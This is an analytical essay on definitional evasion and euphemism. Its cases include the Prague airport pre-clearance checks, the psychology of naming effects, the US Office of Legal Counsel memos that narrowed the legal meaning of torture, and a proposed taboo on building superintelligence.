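# Renaming and redefining forbidden work: euphemism, definitional evasion and a taboo on superintelligence

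## What does it mean to evade a taboo by changing the name?

Definitional evasion means doing what a prohibition exists to stop while arguing that one's conduct falls outside the prohibited category. Critics have accused governments of it in disputes over torture and chemical weapons. It often involves a euphemism, a milder name used in place of a condemned or unpleasant one. But an actor can also change the definition, or rearrange its conduct until the old definition no longer fits.

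The British immigration checks at Prague airport in 2001 are a small, well-documented case. Asylum applications by Czech nationals in the United Kingdom had risen from 515 in 1998 to 1,200 in 2000, and nearly all the applicants were Roma. In February 2001 the two governments agreed that British officers could work at the airport, and from July the officers "pre-cleared" passengers before they boarded. They refused leave to enter to anyone they knew or suspected was planning to claim asylum, and no airline would then carry that person. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are "outside the country" of their nationality, and the people turned back in Prague had not left theirs. Czech nationals made over 200 asylum claims on reaching Britain in the three weeks before the checks began and 20 in the three weeks after. These figures come from *Regina v. Immigration Officer at Prague Airport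 and another* (2004), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard a challenge by six of the passengers and a Roma rights organisation and held that Britain had not breached the Refugee Convention.

### Why a taboo has an edge

A norm is a shared standard for how a given kind of actor ought to behave, whether or not it is law. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable rather than as a drawback to weigh against benefits. Stigma is the discredit attached to an actor or activity once others have put it in a condemned category.

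Norms, stigmas and taboos all work through categories. A norm against torture applies to an act only if the act counts as torture, and the stigma of chemical weapons attaches to a substance only once people class it as a chemical weapon. Conduct that falls outside the category escapes condemnation.

The boundary of what counts as forbidden matters more for a taboo than for an ordinary norm. Someone who breaks an ordinary norm can argue that the breach was small or the benefit large. A taboo rules out that defence, because even weighing the breach against the benefit is an offence. The person can still argue that what they did wasn't the forbidden thing at all, and the stronger the taboo, the more they stand to gain from winning that argument.

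A court will apply the exact text of a written rule even when the result is bad. A taboo, however, depends mostly on how people react, and people often judge by resemblance. A reading of the rule that satisfies a judge may not persuade someone who recognises the conduct as what the taboo forbids.

### Letter, purpose and norm

The political scientist Zoltan Buzas, who has given the fullest account of this behaviour in international relations, opens *Evading international law* (2017) with the Prague checks. He defines evasion as intentionally complying with the letter of the law but not its purpose, in order to shrink an inconvenient obligation in an arguably legal way. His argument starts from the old observation that drafters write rules to serve some aim but never capture that aim exactly, so the text covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct.

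Conduct can follow the letter of a rule, its purpose, both or neither. Buzas illustrates the four cases with the international convention on whaling, which aimed at conservation and an orderly industry. Australia and others followed both by respecting the quotas or giving up whaling. The Soviet Union followed neither, hunting with little regard for quotas, protected species or closed seasons. A state whose ships hunt past the end of the season because a storm has cut off their radios breaks the letter while trying to serve the purpose. Only the fourth case, keeping to the letter while defeating the purpose, is evasion, and his example is Japan, which on his reading went on whaling commercially under an exemption for scientific research.

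Anyone who checks conduct against the text alone will record the evader as compliant, even though evasion may do as much harm as an outright breach. Buzas therefore calls evasion a false positive. More inspectors and heavier penalties deter breaches of the text but may do little to stop evasion. He expects evasion above all where the gap between letter and purpose is wide and the actor has the legal resources to exploit it, which suggests that rich and well-advised actors will evade more than others.

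Buzas (2018), in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?*, shifts the argument from the purpose of a law to the norm behind it. States translate norms into treaty law imperfectly, leaving gaps that let a government violate the norm without breaking the law. A government uses these gaps when some groups press it to violate the norm and others press it to comply. It can then give the first groups the policy they want and show the others a clean legal record. His cases are France's expulsion of Roma immigrants and the segregation of Roma children in Czech schools.

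The school case shows a gap between the norm and the law. Buzas understands the norm of racial equality to include equal treatment, equal opportunity and equal outcomes. That is more than the treaties require, as the legal scholar Helfer (2022) notes in *Evading International Norms*, a review of Buzas's book of the same title. Czech authorities placed many Roma children in remedial schools for children with mental disabilities, and by the mid-1980s almost half of all Roma children were in special schools. Courts can later close such a gap, however. In 2007, Helfer adds, the European Court of Human Rights found that the tests used to assign pupils put a disproportionate number of Roma children into inferior schooling, and that this was indirect discrimination.

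The weak point in this theory is the word "purpose", as the Prague judgment shows. Counsel for the passengers conceded that the Convention's express terms did not cover their clients, and asked for a generous reading in light of its humanitarian aims. Lord Bingham agreed that such a treaty should be read generously, but said a court must interpret what states agreed to and has no warrant to enforce what they would have agreed to in an ideal world. States had refused for decades to promise refugees entry, and a 1977 conference that tried to widen their duties had collapsed. Given that history, he saw no bad faith in a government that interpreted the treaty according to its terms.

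Buzas replies to such objections that treaties often state their purposes in their preambles, that these statements are no vaguer than many operative articles, and that scholars who ignore purpose become falsely certain about who complies. This is a fair answer in general, but it works less well for the Refugee Convention, whose preamble refers both to assuring refugees "the widest possible exercise" of their rights and to the unduly heavy burdens that asylum may place on certain countries. Calling the Prague checks evasion therefore means taking a side on what the Convention was for. Any accusation of evasion likewise depends on a view of the rule's purpose, and it is strongest where the rule's makers left a clear record of what they wanted to stop.

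The British government still lost the case, under a different rule. An observer for the Roma rights organisation had watched most flights to Britain on some fifty days in early 2002. He saw officers turn away 68 of 78 Roma travellers and 14 of 6,170 others, which made a Roma passenger about 400 times more likely to be refused. The government offered no positive explanation for the difference. The House of Lords held that the operation was "inherently and systemically discriminatory and unlawful" under both British and international law. The government had built its scheme around the word "outside", which did not protect it from a rule about race. Someone who avoids one rule by staying outside its definition may still break another.

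### Denial, exception and evasion

Instead of renaming a forbidden act, an actor can break the rule openly, break it in secret, or admit the act and claim an exception. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied what people and governments say when someone confronts them with atrocities. In *States of Denial* (2001), he distinguishes literal, interpretive and implicatory denial, categories that help to tell these options apart.

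Literal denial, the claim that nothing happened, goes with secret violation, and a photograph or a document can defeat it. In interpretive denial, the speaker concedes that something happened but disputes what it was, for example by calling forced expulsion a "transfer of populations" or the killing of civilians "collateral damage". Cohen describes this as changing the words to move the event into another class of event. Definitional evasion is a form of interpretive denial. More facts will not settle the dispute, because the speaker has already granted the facts.

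In implicatory denial, a person accepts both the facts and their usual name but rejects what would normally follow, such as blame or a duty to act. Pleading a justified exception is similar, as when someone admits to torture but says a bomb was about to go off. It is not quite the same, because a person who pleads an exception may fully accept that the act was grave and claim only that something graver outweighed it. A person can also violate a taboo openly, without denying anything.

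People combine these defences freely. In 1990 Cohen began working with the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem on allegations that interrogators tortured Palestinian detainees. He recalls that the official and mainstream response included outright denial, attacks on the organisation's credibility, renaming ("yes, something does happen, but it is not torture") and moral justification. Together these defences are inconsistent, since an act that never took place cannot have been justified. They may still work on the public, because a listener who rejects one can accept another.

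An interpretive claim can also be true. Cohen grants that people may struggle in good faith to say whether a practice is torture or harsh but legitimate interrogation. So the form of the argument doesn't show whether the person making it is acting in good faith. One has to look at the conduct and the rule's purpose.

Definitional evasion covers two slightly different practices. Cohen describes speakers who redescribe an act after the fact, while Buzas describes states that arrange the act beforehand so that the innocent description will be accurate. It was true, for example, that the British officers were in Prague and that the passengers had not left.

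Renaming also differs from secret violation in its effect on the rule. A state that argues in public for a narrow meaning of "torture" may change the meaning for everyone, whereas secretly torturing and lying about it leaves the meaning intact. *When Intelligence Accountability Backfires*, an article on the legal justifications that states offer for their intelligence practices, makes a similar argument. It identifies four mechanisms through which strategic justifications weaken the law's power to constrain states, and it describes governments that used the process of being held to account to reshape legal norms around the policies they preferred. If that is right, an evader's argument can weaken a rule long after the dispute that prompted it has ended.

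### Six moves

The ways of escaping a category sort into six moves.

| Move | What the actor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Gives the same conduct another word | A government calls a forced expulsion a "transfer of populations" |
| Reclassifying by purpose | Keeps the conduct and claims a permitted reason for it | Japan hunts whales commercially under an exemption for science |
| Narrowing the definition | Reads or rewrites the category so that it covers less | Australia excludes thousands of islands from its territory for immigration purposes, so asylum seekers who land there have not legally arrived |
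| Staying just under a threshold | Adjusts the conduct to stop short of a limit | A factory that must report emissions above 100 tonnes a year emits 99 |
| Fragmentation | Divides an activity so that no single part meets the definition | A customer splits $18,000 in cash into two deposits because American banks must report those above $10,000 |
| Dilution | Applies the condemned word so broadly that it no longer picks anything out | A United States order of September 2026 gives the name "Super Intelligence" to all artificial intelligence |

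Actual disputes mix these methods. The phrase "enhanced interrogation" came with a narrowed definition of torture, and arguments about tear gas under the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely concerned the purpose of its use. The Prague checks most closely resemble staying under a threshold, except that the limit was a border rather than a number.

The moves differ in how hard they are to undo. Renaming doesn't change the conduct, so anyone who can see the conduct can restore the old name. Fragmentation is harder to undo because each part may be innocent and truthfully described, and an observer has to find and connect all the parts before there is anything to object to. Staying under a threshold is harder still to condemn, because the threshold is there to encourage people to stay below it, and some who do are simply complying. The factory at 99 tonnes may have cut its emissions to get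 there, which is presumably what the rule-makers wanted.

Dilution adds so much to the condemned category that membership stops meaning anything, whereas the other moves take conduct out of the category. It can happen without anyone trying to evade the taboo. Campaigners who stretch a word to condemn more things can dilute it as thoroughly as companies that stretch it to sell more. Cohen saw something like this happen to his own subject. He complained that after "in denial" passed into popular speech, whole societies were soon said to be in denial about everything.

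### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term, defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition leaves open what the intellect is made of. The debate about prohibition concerns AI, so superintelligence there means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. People can argue over what counts as "greatly" and "practically all". A system might far outperform every mathematician and programmer but still be a mediocre judge of character, and two honest people could disagree about whether it qualifies.

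In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close but not identical to Bostrom's definition. Early signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates among them and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By late July 2026, 71,390 people had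 signed, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō.

Turning such a text into a rule requires some technical terms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for intelligence because it is easier to measure, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. A model is the trained network itself, in effect a very large file of numbers. A system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as its instructions, its memory, its tools and other models it works with. The same model can do much more in one system than in another, so a rule about models may miss what a system can do. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company without releasing it, so outsiders may have no chance to see what the model can do.

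No settled taboo on superintelligence exists. The Future of Life Institute observes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it in the coming decade, and companies do not advertise goals that their customers and investors find unthinkable. Even the Statement sets out conditions for lifting the ban, which implies that people might one day rightly choose superintelligence. The proposed norm has a large and varied following, and some bills would write a version of it into law. Any account of how AI developers might evade a taboo is therefore partly a forecast, because it assumes a condemnation that has not yet formed. The evidence has to come largely from torture and chemical weapons, which were already condemned when governments began to argue about the words.

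## Does a softer name change how people judge and act?

Renaming a forbidden act helps the actor only if the new name changes how other people judge it or how readily someone will carry it out. Psychologists have good evidence on judgement but patchier evidence on conduct, much of it from laboratory games played for money.

### Judging the act and the speaker

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, ran four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short descriptions of an action that used either an agreeable or a disagreeable term, such as "Emily working at a meat processing plant" or "Emily working at a slaughterhouse". In the first two studies, they rated how far they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the description was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie. Participants found the action more acceptable when it was described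 with the agreeable term, but regarded both kinds of description as largely honest. In the third study, they rated people who used such terms as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars.

A euphemism is therefore safer for the speaker than the literal denials Cohen described, because an official who uses a mild word for what a photograph shows has said nothing plainly false. In an interview for Kara-Yakoubian's (2021) *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, Walker suggested that this may give a strategic speaker plausible deniability.

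The fourth study gave some participants the facts of the event along with the description, and the choice of word then mattered less. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), a dissertation covering eight experiments and 4,828 participants, reports that knowing about the act reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

These descriptions came from unknown speakers and concerned fictional people, whereas a real audience usually knows who is talking and what they want. The dissertation partly addresses this by comparing loaded political phrases, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", with neutral descriptions of the same policies. Partisans trusted a speaker who used their own side's phrase more than one who spoke neutrally, and they saw a speaker who used the other side's phrase as untrustworthy and immoral. So a euphemism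 may protect a speaker's reputation among allies but damage it among opponents.

A taboo also depends on people's readiness to punish. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants. Euphemistic labels made the offences seem less severe, and people then had less desire to punish the offender. When the researchers openly replaced the euphemism with plain words, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

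### "Torture" and its substitutes

Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) describes five experiments on the euphemism "enhanced interrogation" by two of the university's psychologists, Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski. In the first, 293 people read an article headed either "Torture of Terrorism Suspects" or "Enhanced Interrogation of Terrorism Suspects". Both versions described the same practices. Participants then answered five questions about their attitudes and could sign a petition to make the practices less severe. Two further experiments, with 297 and 316 people, also asked how severe the practices seemed and how distressed participants felt. The fourth used a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people.

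In all of them, people reacted more negatively to "torture" and were more willing to sign the petition against it. Both liberals and conservatives showed the effect. It was slightly stronger among conservatives, according to the study's abstract as Ohio Forum reproduces it.

The fifth experiment, with 1,223 people, added the labels "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation". Both had much the same effect as "enhanced interrogation", even though "harsh" is hardly a flattering word. The effect seems to come from avoiding the word "torture", not from any special persuasive power in the phrase "enhanced interrogation". On this evidence, someone trying to escape a taboo doesn't need a clever euphemism and can use almost any word other than the condemned one.

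Opinion polls complicate this. *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, by Gronke, Rejali and colleagues, compiles 32 polls of roughly 30,000 Americans. On average, 55 percent opposed torture and about 41 percent favoured it, even though most questions were worded to suggest that it might yield useful information. No poll found a majority in favour until June 2009. The archive also includes polls that named particular techniques and one that asked only about "harsh interrogation".

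| What the pollsters asked about | Poll | Accept or favour (%) | Reject or oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shocks | ABC News/Washington Post, 2004 | 17 | 82 |
| Holding a suspect's head under water | ABC News/Washington Post, 2004 | 21 | 78 |
| Punching or kicking | ABC News/Washington Post, 2004 | 29 | 69 |
| "Torture" | ABC News/Washington Post, 2004 | 35 | 63 |
| Loud noise for long periods | ABC News/Washington Post, 2004 | 54 | 45 |
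| Preventing sleep | ABC News/Washington Post, 2004 | 66 | 33 |
| "Harsh interrogation" | Gallup, 2009 | 55 | 36 |

The 2004 figures are the most useful because the same pollsters offered nearly the same choice each time, between acceptable in some cases and never acceptable. More people accepted "torture" than accepted electric shocks or holding someone's head under water, so the condemned word was not the description that put people off most. "Torture" is a general term, and some people who accept it in principle reject specific instances. Gronke and colleagues conclude that physical coercion gets more approval the more vaguely a question describes it. In *Torture and Public Opinion*, a later article for The American Conservative, they add that the public supports the euphemisms for torture but not the acts.

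That last claim is slightly oversimplified. Two-thirds of respondents accepted keeping a prisoner awake, a technique the American government had approved, and a majority accepted prolonged loud noise. Polls about techniques also don't show whether people's answers depend on how they define torture. As *Measuring Support for Torture* points out, someone who accepts sleep deprivation may think it isn't torture, or may think it is torture and approve of it.

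In an Angus Reid poll quoted by The American Prospect, 60 percent of political independents accepted "enhanced interrogation techniques", 43 percent accepted waterboarding and 32 percent accepted torture. The name alone may not explain the gap, because many respondents may have pictured something milder than waterboarding when they heard "enhanced interrogation techniques". The Ohio experiments are better evidence of a pure naming effect, since everyone in them read the same description.

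The press can also report support for a practice under a different name from the one pollsters used. In December 2014, after a Senate committee reported on the CIA's practices, Pew Research Center (2014) polled 1,001 adults. It found that 51 percent thought the agency's interrogation methods were justified and 29 percent did not. Surveys of this kind prompted headlines saying that most Americans supported torture. Blauwkamp, Rowling and Pettit (2018) doubted this. In *Are Americans really okay with torture?*, they varied the framing in a survey experiment and argued that such results were sensitive to framing.

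### One game under two names

The experiments described so far measure opinions and, with the petition, a small political act. Psychologists and economists have used the prisoner's dilemma to test whether a name changes how people treat each other. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

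Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play this game as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game", with the same payoffs. In the version where 48 players each played seven rounds with the same partner, cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the "Community" name, according to the literature review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2023). The studies involved American students, and Israeli pilots and their instructors. The researchers also asked people who knew the players to predict who would cooperate. The players' reputations did not help them predict this, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

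*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when told that the game represented "international negotiations" than when told it represented "economic bargaining". Later experiments have had mixed results. In the largest prisoner's dilemma experiment in the review by Bernold and colleagues, with 448 players and a single round, cooperation was 18.5 points higher under the name "Community" than under "Stock Market". Another experiment, with 204 players, found a difference of 10.7 points, and one with 52 players found 8.9 points in the opposite direction. The effects are generally weaker in public goods games, where several players decide how much to pay into a shared pot.

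Bernold and colleagues ran public goods games with 188 people in Zurich, under the names "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" and plain "Game". People contributed more under "Community" than under "Wall Street" when they played ten rounds, but there was no such effect in a single round. Judging by the whole literature, names can change behaviour, but the effect depends heavily on the setting, and the original 35 points probably overestimates its usual size.

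The 448-player experiment in *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) also tested why the name matters. The difference between the names vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own action, and also when the players moved in turn. The word "Community" therefore seems to change what players expect from one another, which matters only when each has to guess what the other will do. If the word made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too.

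Such expectations also matter to a taboo, because people are more likely to condemn an act openly if others seem ready to join in. Just before the 2008 election, Gronke and colleagues asked 1,000 people for their own view of torture and then for their guess at the average American's. Nearly two-thirds overestimated public support. The 30 percent who thought torture "sometimes" justified believed that 62 percent of the country agreed with them. A poll that reports majority support for something vaguely worded could reinforce this mistake, and a shared word that carries condemnation could help correct it. None of these studies tested either effect directly.

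### The person doing the act

The psychologist Albert Bandura focused on how a name affects the person who uses it. He argued that most people hold back from cruelty because they expect to feel guilt or self-contempt afterwards. Ordinary people can still do terrible things if something switches off this restraint, a process he called moral disengagement. He listed eight ways this happens. For example, people can tell themselves that the act serves a worthy end, that someone in authority is responsible, or that the victim deserved it. Another is euphemistic labelling, as when a pilot who is "servicing a target" need not think of himself as killing anyone. Bandura cited a 1975 experiment by Diener and colleagues in which adults behaved more aggressively when the experimenters used sanitized words for assault than when they spoke of aggression.

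If Bandura is right, a euphemism can do harm even when it never fools the public. The anthropologist Gusterson (2014) makes a similar point about the term "enhanced interrogation", which he believes dulls the distress of the people whose job is to inflict pain. He calls this "moral anesthesia", a term he borrows from the anthropologist Didier Fassin.

It is harder to establish how much a softer name contributes compared with the other seven mechanisms of moral disengagement. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* reports an experiment in which the same participants considered several bullying situations. Euphemistic labelling was more common when the victim was likable than when the victim was mean, which makes sense if people soften their words when they cannot blame the victim. But the differences between situations were small, between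 0.10 and 0.21 standard deviations, compared with up to 0.74 for moral justification, the belief that the act serves a good end. The experiment also leaves open whether using a euphemism makes people behave worse, since it only shows when they use one.

According to *The enhanced interrogator*, James Mitchell, a psychologist who interrogated prisoners for the CIA, knew that some people would find what he was about to do "unethical, maybe even monstrous", and he had trouble sleeping. He decided that protecting thousands of people made it a patriotic duty, and he took comfort in the methods being lawful, authorized and monitored. Mitchell gave this account after the fact and in his own defense, but the reasons he gives are a good cause and official permission, and the name plays little part in them. A softer name may still have helped indirectly, because officials can more easily authorize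 something they don't have to call torture.

### How long a euphemism lasts

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that euphemisms wear out. He calls this the "euphemism treadmill". People think in concepts, so a new word for a disliked thing soon takes on the feelings that the thing arouses, and speakers then need another word. "Toilet", for example, was once a delicate term, but English speakers came to find it coarse and replaced it with "bathroom". If Pinker is right, a softer name changes people's reactions only temporarily.

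The torture experiments suggest that a euphemism can keep its effect for years. Rios and Mischkowski ran their last two experiments about two years after the Senate report and some fourteen years after the CIA's programme began. By then Americans had heard a great deal about what "enhanced interrogation" meant, but the phrase still softened their judgement. A euphemism probably loses its effect faster when people often encounter what it describes, as they do with toilets. Few people ever see an interrogation, so the public may know the practice mainly through its name.

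### Names for advanced AI

Pollsters have asked about advanced AI under several names, but generally used only one name per question. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they supported banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and averaged the answers with those to two other items, on very large data centres and on sentient machines. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether "AI" is an opportunity or a risk and whether it requires regulation. Because the two surveys asked different questions, we could learn little about the effect of the names by comparing their answers.

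A limited search of preprints found no experiment that gives all participants the same description of an advanced system and randomly varies whether it is called "superintelligence", "AGI" or "advanced AI", though one may exist. Such an experiment could easily copy the design of the fifth Ohio experiment.

Its result is hard to guess. Walker's studies found that wording matters most when people know few details, and most people know little about what a superintelligent system would be like, which suggests a large effect. But the Ohio effect came from aversion to a word that people already condemned, whereas some people will hear "superintelligence" as a threat and others as a compliment. The word's associations may also be shifting, now that the American government has applied it to all AI, so an experiment run before September 2026 might have a different result if repeated today.

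## How did "enhanced interrogation" avoid the word torture?

A mild phrase could soften public opinion, but it gave CIA officers no legal protection. Torture committed abroad is a US federal crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, or by death if the victim dies. The CIA therefore asked the Justice Department whether the statute covered what it planned to do. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, answered on 1 August 2002 that it did not. Its lawyers reached that conclusion partly by reading words in the statute narrowly and partly by judging each technique separately.

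### The treaty and the statute

Article 1 of the UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering for a purpose such as getting information or a confession. The definition covers only acts that an official inflicts, instigates or consents to. Article 16 deals with other "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". States must work to prevent this too, but the Convention requires them to criminalize only torture. The Convention therefore has a category just below torture that is still forbidden but carries less stigma and a smaller risk of prosecution.

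The United States had narrowed the definition long before the attacks of September 2001. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1990, it attached an "understanding", a statement of how the country reads a treaty. Under it, an act is torture only if the person "specifically intended" severe pain or suffering. Mental suffering counts only if it amounts to prolonged harm and has one of four causes:

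- severe physical pain, inflicted or threatened
- mind-altering drugs, or other procedures calculated to disrupt the senses or personality profoundly, used or threatened
- a threat of imminent death
- a threat to do any of these things to someone else

Congress later copied this wording almost exactly into the criminal statute.

John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, built on that overlap in a letter to the White House counsel. He argued that a treaty binds a state only as far as the state has consented, and that the United States had consented to the Convention only as modified by the American understanding (Office of Legal Counsel, 2002). Since the statute repeated that understanding, any interrogation that satisfied the statute would also satisfy the treaty. The lawyers then had to interpret only the words of the American statute.

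### Narrowing "severe" and "intended"

Yoo drafted the main memo, which went out under the name of the office's head, Jay Bybee. Bybee (2002), in *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, noted that the statute left "severe" undefined. He consulted dictionaries, which described severe pain as hard to endure, and then found the phrase "severe pain" in statutes on health benefits. Those laws define a medical emergency by symptoms, "including severe pain", that are bad enough for a sensible layperson to expect that, without immediate treatment, the patient's health would be in serious jeopardy or an organ or bodily function would be seriously harmed. Bybee concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain that accompanies death, organ failure or serious impairment of bodily function.

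This doesn't follow, because the health statutes treat severe pain as a warning sign and don't define how much pain is severe. A patient can be in severe pain from a harmless condition. Bybee also made the language stronger, turning "serious jeopardy" to health into death and "serious dysfunction" of an organ into organ failure. Pulling out someone's fingernails doesn't threaten any organ, but few people would hesitate to call it torture.

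Bybee read the intent requirement just as narrowly. Inflicting severe pain had to be the interrogator's "precise objective", and knowing that it would result was not enough. He borrowed a Supreme Court example of a man who robs a bank at gunpoint and then waits for the police because he wants treatment for alcoholism in prison. The man knowingly takes the money but doesn't intend to keep it.

On this reading, an interrogator might say that his objective was information, not pain. But one of the rulings Bybee quoted distinguishes acting "because of" a result from acting in spite of it, which weakens that defense, since the interrogator inflicts pain because he expects it to make the prisoner talk. Bybee himself thought that if a defendant knew his actions would cause such pain, a jury would in all likelihood infer that he intended it.

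The good-faith defence was probably more useful to the CIA. According to Bybee, an honest belief that prolonged mental harm would not result was a complete defence, and in theory even an unreasonable belief would be enough. Interrogators could show good faith by surveying the professional literature, consulting experts and reviewing past experience. The CIA had done all three, and a second memo of the same day cited them as evidence of good faith.

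Bybee also argued that the president's powers as commander in chief might bar a prosecution, and that necessity or self-defence might excuse an interrogator who broke the statute. These are arguments for an exception, whereas the others are that the act is not torture. Lawyers routinely argue in the alternative, but this combination resembles the one Cohen encountered in Israel.

### Ten techniques, one at a time

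The second memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), concerned one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA then believed to be one of al-Qaeda's most senior members. The agency proposed ten techniques: grabbing him by the collar, holding his face, slapping him, pushing him into a flexible wall, making him stand against a wall until his muscles tired, putting him in stress positions, confining him in a box, putting an insect in the box with him, keeping him awake for up to eleven days, and waterboarding him.

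Bybee went through the list twice, first asking whether each technique caused severe physical pain. He reasoned that holding a man's face causes no pain, and that stress positions cause muscle fatigue, which falls well short of the pain of organ failure. He said that the slap lands on a fleshy part of the face, and that a rolled towel protects the prisoner's neck when he hits the wall.

Waterboarding was harder to distinguish from torture. Interrogators tie the prisoner to a sloping bench, cover his nose and mouth with a cloth and pour water on it for 20 to 40 seconds, which makes him feel he is drowning. Bybee wrote that this inflicted no pain. The statute also prohibits severe "suffering", but he treated "pain or suffering" as a single idea, and added that waterboarding was in any case too brief to count as suffering.

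He then considered mental suffering, and accepted that the waterboard was a threat of imminent death, one of the four causes of mental harm listed in the statute. He concluded that it was not torture only because the statute also required prolonged harm, which he took to mean months or years, and the CIA had told him that it expected no such harm.

The agency based this expectation largely on the training that American forces receive in resisting interrogation. Of 26,829 students who took the Air Force course between 1992 and 2001, instructors withdrew 0.14 percent for psychological reasons. That course did not include the waterboard, so for evidence about it the CIA relied on trainers and psychologists who knew of its use in the Navy. Trainees, unlike prisoners, also know that their own side is running the exercise and will stop it. Bybee relied on this difference when he found that the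 waterboard threatened death, because the prisoner would not know about the safeguards, but he ignored it when he took reassurance from the trainees' good health.

Bybee's legal advice on using an insect shows how exactly he could specify what would keep the CIA just under the threshold for torture. The CIA wanted to tell Abu Zubaydah, who seemed to fear insects, that it was putting a stinging insect in his box, and then put in something harmless, such as a caterpillar. Bybee warned that this might count as a threat of severe pain or death. He said interrogators should either tell Abu Zubaydah that the sting could not cause either, or put the insect in without leading him to believe that it could.

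The lawyers did briefly consider the techniques together, though critics sometimes say they never did. Both memos acknowledged that courts look at a whole course of conduct. On physical pain, Bybee reasoned that some techniques caused none and others only discomfort, so the total could not be severe, especially as the CIA had promised no "substantial repetition". He added up the techniques as if a prisoner kept awake for days would feel each one as a rested man would. On mental suffering, Bybee admitted he was unsure whether a rapid escalation ending in the waterboard would amount to a threat of severe pain, and again relied on the absence of prolonged harm.

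In the 1970s, Ireland complained about five techniques that British forces had used on detainees in Northern Ireland, including hooding, wall-standing and sleep deprivation. The European Commission of Human Rights called their combined use torture. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights, which also assessed them in combination, ruled that they were inhuman and degrading but not torture. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, observes that the European institutions left the threshold of torture ambiguous. Bybee used this ambiguity, citing international decisions on such techniques as evidence that a wide range of them fell below the threshold.

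### A wider definition and the same answer

The main memo leaked in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. Daniel Levin, then acting head of the office, signed the replacement, *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004). He rejected the organ-failure test and the idea that pain must be "excruciating and agonizing", a phrase the Reagan administration had proposed for the American understanding of the treaty. The Senate had not adopted the phrase, which critics thought set the threshold too high. Levin held that severe physical suffering could be torture even without severe pain, which removed one of Bybee's grounds for approving the waterboard. He left out the passages on presidential power and possible defences.

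In a footnote, however, Levin wrote that he had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions would change. Yoo cited this in his book *War by Other Means* (2006), arguing that the new opinion differed from the old one mainly for appearances. His critics could agree with him on that point. The organ-failure test had caused most of the outrage, but the office still considered the techniques lawful without it, so its approval must have depended more on the requirement of prolonged harm, the CIA's assurances and the separate treatment of each technique.

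Steven Bradbury, who succeeded Levin, issued two opinions dated 10 May 2005. The first, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, applied Levin's standard to each technique individually. In the second, the Office of Legal Counsel (2005) acknowledged that a complete analysis also had to consider the techniques' combined effects, since one might make a prisoner unusually susceptible to pain from another. Bradbury still found the combination lawful, provided that interrogators kept to the limits and medical staff monitored the prisoner. James Comey, then deputy attorney general, accepted the first opinion but objected to the second, according to emails he wrote that spring.

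In 2002, the lawyers had assumed that some harsh methods might be cruel, inhuman or degrading without being torture. On 30 May 2005, Bradbury (2005) considered whether the CIA's methods were cruel, inhuman or degrading. The United States had tied that phrase to its own Constitution, under which courts ask whether official conduct "shocks the conscience". Bradbury wrote that the Supreme Court had never set a precise test for this and that he could not offer one. He nevertheless concluded that the programme did not shock the conscience, so the lawyers now classed the techniques as neither torture nor cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

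### What interrogators did under the label

The Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its study of the CIA programme in December 2014. The committee counted 119 prisoners, at least 39 of whom underwent "enhanced" techniques. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the government's standard for detention.

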